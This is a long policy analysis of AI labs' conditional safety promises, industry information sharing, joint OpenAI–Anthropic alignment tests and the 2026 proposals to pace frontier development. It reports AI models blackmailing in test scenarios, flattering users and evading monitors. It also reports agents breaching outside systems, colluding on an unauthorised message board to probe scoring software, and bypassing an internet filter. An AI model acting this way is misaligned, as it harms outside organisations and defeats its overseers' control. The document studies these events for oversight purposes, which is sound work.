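OpenAI's promise to assist a rival would also be hard to enforce. The Charter is a public statement of principles, and it gives a rival no obvious way to make OpenAI help. The agreements behind OpenAI's corporate restructuring provide slightly more means of enforcement. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the business must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions, and the nonprofit that oversees it can appoint and remove its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can also require the business to reduce risks. In the Charter, OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve safe and beneficial AGI,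 so the committee could in principle treat assisting a rival as part of the mission, though none of the powers the group describes would oblige it to do so.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, because its new principles did not mention doing so. But the older promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in late June. According to Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, one commentator has urged OpenAI to honour the promise by surrendering the race, arguing that Anthropic prioritises safety and OpenAI does not. OpenAI has given no public sign that it will do so.

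### Safeguards that can fall when a rival's do

OpenAI has another promise that depends on competitors, but this one allows it to take less care. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks from its models, that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess whether the adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

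The case for making a promise depend on competitors rests on marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what others have already created. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same help. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its developer adds a new danger even if another has already escaped.

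Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the term included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who was concerned about a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent such a race, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

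Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI could follow the framework without carrying out any particular measure to reduce risk. If they are right, the requirements that the competitor term relaxes were not firm to begin with.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI could keep, change or drop the competitor term in that rewrite.

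Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition could justify never adopting a measure, so it is broader than OpenAI's, which applies only after a rival has released something dangerous.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause came to depend on its lead

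Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments, under which a model that passed a certain level of capability would need stricter safeguards. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, it would pause training of any model at least as capable. It also promised to withdraw a released model, or delete a model's weights (its trained parameters), if milder measures did not reduce the risk enough, though it expected this to be rare.

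Anthropic could weaken even this promise. In a footnote, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's board could also change the policy at any time.

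Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, consider this the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from the measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

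| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To be at least as safe as those competitors | Yes, until it is |
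| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic explained that this threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. Neither promise to delay applies until one of Anthropic's models has crossed the threshold or is about to.

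The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case, although it is the most dangerous one in race models. A single reckless entrant near the frontier is enough to create this situation, because Anthropic would then have no clear lead and not every competitor would be safe.

Even a real lead allows only a limited delay. Anthropic has not specified how long a lead it considers significant, but suppose the threshold is three months and Anthropic is six months ahead. If its closest rival keeps up its pace, Anthropic can delay for three months before the promise lapses, whether or not the model is safe by then.

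In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The addition, which Anthropic describes as a clarification, does not commit the company to a pause.

#### Arguments over the change

Anthropic's main reason for making its promises depend on competitors is that a slowdown could leave the least careful developers in front, a warning it has given before. It also says that a careful company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

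Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. These uncertain results were a poor basis for asking other companies or governments to act, especially when the US government was putting competitiveness first.

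Some of the stricter safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers it currently impossible to protect against the most capable state hackers and expects that doing so will require help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to pause for a very long time if a model needed such protection.

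A sceptic can reply that Anthropic dropped the pledge just before it might have become a burden. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. If the company best known for caution cannot make such a commitment, its rivals have an easy excuse not to make one.

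The old policy's record partly supports the critics. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop better safeguards and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had moved first, which a company cannot do if it waits for its rivals. However, Anthropic also says the safeguards it introduced under the policy were manageable. Rivals might not follow it in a pause, because that would be a heavier burden.

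The new policy makes it easier to see when Anthropic is using competitors to justify a risk. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it considers the risk from the industry high but goes ahead partly because others would create that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. These rules expose the decision to criticism, but they still allow Anthropic to go ahead.

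### Anthropic's offer to pause if others do

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said it expected the company would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition does not require every developer in the world to take part, but others must be able to check that those near the frontier have slowed or paused.

The wording is weaker than that of OpenAI's Charter, because the company says what it expects to do without promising to do it. The offer also depends on who counts as near the frontier. If Chinese companies six or seven months behind count, a pause needs their agreement and some way to inspect their work. Otherwise, they could catch up during a pause of that length. Companies that turned such offers into mutual promises might also break antitrust law.

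OpenAI paused some of its work in August after a series of security incidents. Anthropic first responded that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause was only partial, so it was a limited test of Anthropic's offer, but the response suggests how easily a company can decide that a rival's reasons for stopping do not apply to it.

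OpenAI has paused without waiting for a rival. In November, after that autumn's wider pacing commitments, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing training and holding back models whenever the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company may therefore slow down for its own reasons, but OpenAI also decides for itself when it has met its standards.

### Which promises keep two firms careful

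These promises take three basic forms: "I stop if you lead", "I stop if you stop" and "I loosen if you loosen". An example with two firms, A and B, shows how differently they work.

#### "I stop if you stop"

Suppose two firms each promise to stop if the other stops. They keep their promises if both stop, but also if both race, because each is waiting for the other. If they are already racing, one of them has to stop first for the race to end.

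Take the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma as monthly amounts, so that each firm gets 3 if both stop and 2 if both race. If A stops first, it gets 0 for a month, which is 2 less than before. If B then follows, A gains 1 in every later month. If B does not follow, A starts racing again. Let *q* be the chance that B follows and *n* the number of months left after the first. Going first is worthwhile if

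*qn* > 2.

A needs only a little more than a one-in-ten chance that B will follow when 20 months are left, but more than an even chance when four months are left. An offer like Anthropic's is therefore more likely to start a pause if a company tests it early.

Once both firms have stopped, the pause lasts only if neither gains by cheating. A firm that secretly resumes gets 4 instead of 3 each month until its rival notices, and 2 instead of 3 each month afterwards. If detection takes three months, the firm gains 3 in total before it is caught, so the threat of renewed racing deters cheating only if more than three months remain after detection. Slow checks could therefore undo a pause just before the firms expected to reach transformative AI.

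#### "I loosen if you loosen"

Suppose firms A and B both start with a safety level of 10, and each promises to stay slightly above the other. If B cuts its level to 6, A can fall to 6.5, but B has no reason to go lower, so the decline stops. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective would work this way.

The result changes if the firms misjudge each other. A firm can see little of its rival's internal precautions, so suppose each underestimates the other's level of precaution by one point and keeps its own half a point above its estimate.

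| Step | Firm that moves | Level it believes its rival has | Its own new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 9 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | B | 7.5 | 8 |

The level reaches zero after 20 steps, even though each firm believed throughout that it was the more careful one. OpenAI's other conditions could prevent this, since OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and assess the effect on overall risk. But each cut in the table is small, and a firm that assessed only the latest cut might find no meaningful increase in risk each time. To detect the cumulative effect, it would have to compare its current safeguards with its original ones.

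Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards works in the opposite direction. If B finds an inexpensive way to improve its safeguards, A copies it, and neither firm's promise gives it a reason to reverse the change. But the promise covers only safeguards that A can adopt at a cost similar to or lower than B's, and it does not commit A to delay anything.

#### "I stop if you lead"

If two firms each promise to stop when a careful competitor is ahead, they do not have to wait for each other, because only one can be ahead. If firm A leads and firm B accepts that A is careful, B stops and the race between them ends. If the firms are level, or if each believes it is ahead, neither stops. Even if B stops, A remains free to use its larger lead to build more capable models, unless it has promised otherwise.

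Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads would fill that gap. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a significant lead, and OpenAI honours its Charter and stops. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would no longer shrink, and Anthropic would have to delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Together the two promises would keep both firms careful, though neither would be enough alone.

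These promises do not work together if OpenAI leads and Anthropic is behind, because OpenAI's Charter does not commit it to delay when it leads, and Anthropic has not promised to stop for a rival that is ahead. The arrangement also fails if a third developer has made no promises. Suppose this developer is six months behind A and keeps going while A delays. Once A no longer has a significant lead over it, A's promise to delay no longer applies, even though B has stopped.

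## Sharing safety information through the Frontier Model Forum and joint tests

A company usually gives up less by telling a rival about a hazard than by slowing down because of one. Leading developers can already share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later.

According to *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum identifies good safety practices and supports standards, advances research on AI safety, and helps companies, governments and academics share information. It concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and it does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. Meserole told a US congressional subcommittee that the Forum had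 allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

The founders also planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum now describes its leadership as the director and the members' board, with no obvious role for outsiders who might press the companies to share more.

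To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has a record of taking safety seriously, according to the Forum's *Membership*. The first requirement is fairly loose because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A Chinese developer six or seven months behind the leaders could therefore meet it. But in June 2026 all six members were American, and Elon Musk's xAI was not among them. Requiring a safety record makes sense for a group that exchanges dangerous information, but it can exclude the developers who most need the Forum's help.

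### The 2025 agreement

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and poisoned training data |
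| Threats | Attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them | Likely attackers, their methods and signs of an intrusion |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action |

Sharing is voluntary, and only member companies receive the information, which they may use only for safety and security. A company that learns of a jailbreak may test its own models against it, strengthen its defences or create training data to fix the weakness, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

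The Forum had already tried this on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other companies.

In February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and to build datasets for testing how models respond. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no count of the exchanges and no example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, but in May the channel still connected only its six members.

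The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check how soon a member should share a discovery, who decides whether it qualifies, or what happens to a company that misuses a rival's information. They also cannot tell whether all six companies contribute. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can receive every warning without giving any, and the Forum's statement that members have shared information would be true even if two of them had done nearly all the sharing.

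Some sharing serves the members' commercial interests as well as safety. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies have used the Forum to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of their models. A company has much less to gain from telling its rivals about its own failures.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

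In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from two other practices that people often confuse with it.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, ideally before anything goes wrong | After a serious incident, within a set time | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a developer informing an authority | The developer's own teams, outside specialists and affected parties |
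| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |

Companies usually share information voluntarily, but the law usually requires them to report incidents. The Forum thinks near misses and minor incidents are better suited to voluntary sharing. If the law required companies to report every anomaly, authorities might overlook the serious cases among the trivial ones. Companies would also share less if a confidential warning to a competitor triggered a duty to inform a regulator.

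These are reasonable concerns, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so a narrow duty suits them. Voluntary reporting is weakest when a near miss is embarrassing or could expose the company to a lawsuit. The Forum acknowledges that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage.

Meserole asked for clearer guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because trusted relationships take time to build. Strengthening existing channels would be faster, but it would also leave the current members in control of their main private channel.

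### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct form of cooperation in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison.

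Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models because the filters would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe how the models themselves behave. ChatGPT and other finished products may have had further safeguards.

Anthropic did much of its testing with a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Starting from 250 prompts, this version played users and made up their situations, and another copy of Claude scored the responses. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI relied more on standard tests, such as hiding a password in a model's instructions and trying to trick the model into revealing it.

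| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with bombs, drugs or planned attacks, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals | Clear in about 4% of extreme test cases for o3 and under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in an invented scenario | 9% of samples for o3 and 1% for o4-mini |
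| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
| OpenAI | Resistance to jailbreaks | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Factual accuracy | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more answers |

Anthropic judged that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, meaning badly at odds with its developer's intentions. But it saw worrying behaviour in all of them, and every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Some models questioned a simulated user's delusions at first but encouraged them after a few turns.

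Neither company wanted readers to treat the results as a ranking. Anthropic had to alter the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their rates cannot be compared with those of other models. It also ran most tests with software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. Claude models were much better at completing a harmful task without a monitor noticing, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to software that discarded the other models' earlier reasoning. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the automatic grader made errors, and Claude matched o3 once researchers allowed for them.

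The exercise still produced evidence that neither company could have obtained alone. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's own best models or better, a finding that is more convincing from a competitor than from OpenAI itself. Each company also tested for behaviour that the other examined less often. OpenAI highlighted Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to.

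However, the results came too late to affect any decision to release the models. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by then, so the results gave little information about its newest system. Testing before release would do more to prevent harm, but it would show each company how far the other had progressed.

Anthropic welcomed further outside tests but announced no date for another exchange. It expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require familiarity with another company's models. It thought publishing the tests would help more developers. OpenAI also saw a role for independent evaluators, such as the US and UK government institutes that test AI. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access because of a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint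 alignment tests* (2025).

### Which information lowers risk and which speeds up the race

Flaws are among the most useful things to share, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable model. Suppose the same jailbreak works on the models of all six Forum members, and each company has an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering it and fixing its own model. Without sharing, an attacker who tries all six models is almost certain to find one still vulnerable. If companies tell each other about the flaw and all fix it, the attacker succeeds only if none of them discovered it, and the chance of that is 12 per cent.

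If a seventh developer has the same flaw and the same chance of finding it, but does not belong to the group, the attacker's chance of success rises to 74 per cent. Bringing the newcomer into the exchange would cut that to 8 per cent, if it fixed the flaw and did not leak it. This is a strong argument for the Forum's plan to share with other developers, although the argument is weaker for a company that cannot keep secrets or does not intend to fix anything.

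Other information can help rivals to compete as well as to avoid harm.

| Information | How sharing can lower risk | How sharing can speed up the race |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws and jailbreaks | Other companies fix the same weakness | A rival may be ready to release its model sooner |
| Incidents and near misses | Other companies look for the same failure | Details may show what an unreleased model can do |
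| A company's own precautions | Rivals do not underestimate its care and relax theirs | Weak precautions may persuade rivals to cut corners too |
| Safety training methods | Taking care becomes cheaper | Some methods also make models more capable |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Others can prepare defences | Rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are |
| General training methods | Little direct benefit | Followers catch up faster |

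The agreement's category of "capabilities of concern" is the hardest to classify. Suppose a member warns the others that its unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. They can prepare for similar behaviour in their own models, but they also learn that a competitor may be ahead, and in the model from *Racing to the Precipice* such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The Forum's limits on use do not solve this problem, because even if a company obeys a rule against using the warning to train a better model, the warning can still affect how fast its executives decide to move.

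A member could reduce that risk by describing the danger without giving test scores or a release date. It could also tell a government before telling its rivals, since a government can prepare defences without competing to build the next model. Secrecy matters less for models that are already public, because rivals who can predict progress closely learn little from a private warning about them. Meserole notes that researchers in early 2025 predicted a top score of 87 per cent on a software engineering test by early 2026, when the leading models scored about 80.

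Training methods are also difficult to classify, because the same technique can improve both safety and performance. OpenAI concluded from the joint tests that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to do best, and that reasoning improves both safety and performance. If OpenAI explained in detail how it trains these models, a less careful developer might build a safer model but would also get closer to the frontier. Publishing the tests, as Anthropic recommends, reveals less about the training methods, though a developer can use a good test to guide its own training.

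The conditional promises in the previous section can break down if companies underestimate each other's precautions. The three categories the Forum has published cover dangers, and none requires a company to disclose how much testing it does or which safeguards it has dropped. The joint tests revealed more, because a company that tests a rival's model doesn't have to rely on the rival's account of how the model behaves. But they still showed little about the rival's internal precautions, such as how well it contains a model during testing.

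### Whether the warnings came in time

Those internal precautions failed in 2026 at two Forum members, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face was the best-known victim of OpenAI's models. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left them connected. The Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

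| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place, and nobody notices |
| May | The behaviour that later leads to the Hugging Face breach appears at OpenAI |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its own tests and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
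| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three of its incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and urges other developers to carry out similar reviews |

CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which covered the technical study OpenAI released in August, gives the date in May. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had also exploited a flaw in OpenAI's own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

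Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI (2026) mentions the Forum in its July account. The channel is confidential, so members may have exchanged warnings without outsiders knowing. But Anthropic says it began its review in response to the incident OpenAI had disclosed publicly. If it received an earlier private warning, that warning did not lead it to find the three incidents.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and identified its incidents within a day of starting. If a warning had prompted a similar search in late May, Anthropic might have found the April incidents almost two months sooner and prevented any later ones. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw and Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open, but a message to check whether test environments were really sealed would have applied to both companies.

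But OpenAI had to understand what was happening before it could send such a message. Its security team had noticed unusual activity, but the company apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outside firm until Hugging Face said so, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A better channel between companies might have helped with the signs OpenAI saw, if it had been required to share them routinely without anyone first deciding they were important, but it would not have helped with the signs OpenAI missed.

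The earlier breach inside OpenAI was close to what the Forum calls a precursor event, which its May brief had recommended that companies share voluntarily. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so before July. A legal duty to report such breaches would give companies a stronger reason to look for them, though it would not guarantee that they notice them.

Even a prompt warning to all six members would not have reached Hugging Face or Irregular, which do not belong to the Forum. OpenAI had to contact the maker of the flawed software separately. But the public announcements in July were open to anyone, including developers outside the Forum whose test environments might have had the same weaknesses.

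## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development together

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, no longer thought that investing in safety was enough, and he called for pacing across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models could not act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

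### What changed minds

One of Amodei's reasons is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That share does not show how much research has sped up, since writing code is only part of research. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei also says that AI cannot yet build its successor without human involvement, but may be able to soon.

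His other reason is that in July, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

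The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, since other developers, including Anthropic, have had milder incidents.

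Employees had already raised the issue in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 AI workers signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's central request, that governments support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were therefore asking for the means to slow down later, which is easier for a company to endorse than an immediate slowdown.

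### Amodei's September plan

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies and governments need not take them strictly in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

| Step | Who would act | What they would do | Commitments by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer | Give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access | Public promises from Anthropic and OpenAI |
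| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with government support | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | No agreed limit on pace |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate on pace as far as they can verify compliance | A channel between the United States and China for reporting incidents |

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices. Amodei wants evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without evaluators, a company could not be sure that a rival had kept a promise to slow down.

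Companies would negotiate the second step with their direct competitors. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The third step depends on governments that do not trust each other.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

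Of these replies, only Altman's included a new commitment. Zuckerberg's position, that each company can decide for itself when to wait, lets the least cautious company determine the outcome.

Amodei (2026) also expects good practices to spread without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies almost always become more interested in them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method suits practices that don't slow a company down much, because a rival that copies a long delay could lose far more than it gains in recruitment.

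### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic began giving METR access in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. The access is wide, but narrower than "employee-like" would ordinarily suggest.

| What Amodei promised in September | What METR had by mid-October |
|---|---|
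| Continuing, employee-like access | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Assessment of training as well as finished models | No routine access to model architecture, meaning how a model is built |
| Reports on incidents and broken commitments | Freedom to publish findings, though Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information |

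METR also cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can publicly object when Anthropic removes something, but cannot reveal what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter, after an internal review.

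Anthropic agreed to these publication rights only after some resistance. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA quotes a source who said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits on its access.

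Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also created a middle tier of evaluators who could publish without approval but would see less than METR.

Six people may be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six might still be enough to check a few specific promises, such as one about when a training run would start.

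A company that picks its own evaluators may also avoid the toughest ones. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially, which removes one source of bias. METR's team must keep its work secret from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could stop METR from giving other developers a warning they need.

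### The pauses and delays of 2026

Several companies had already stopped some of their work before Amodei's first essay. The table leaves out delays of a few days and shows how different the later delays were.

| When | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Wider release of its Mythos model |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August |
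| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training tasks, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It usually follows pretraining, the long, expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities by predicting huge amounts of text.

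In another escape on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

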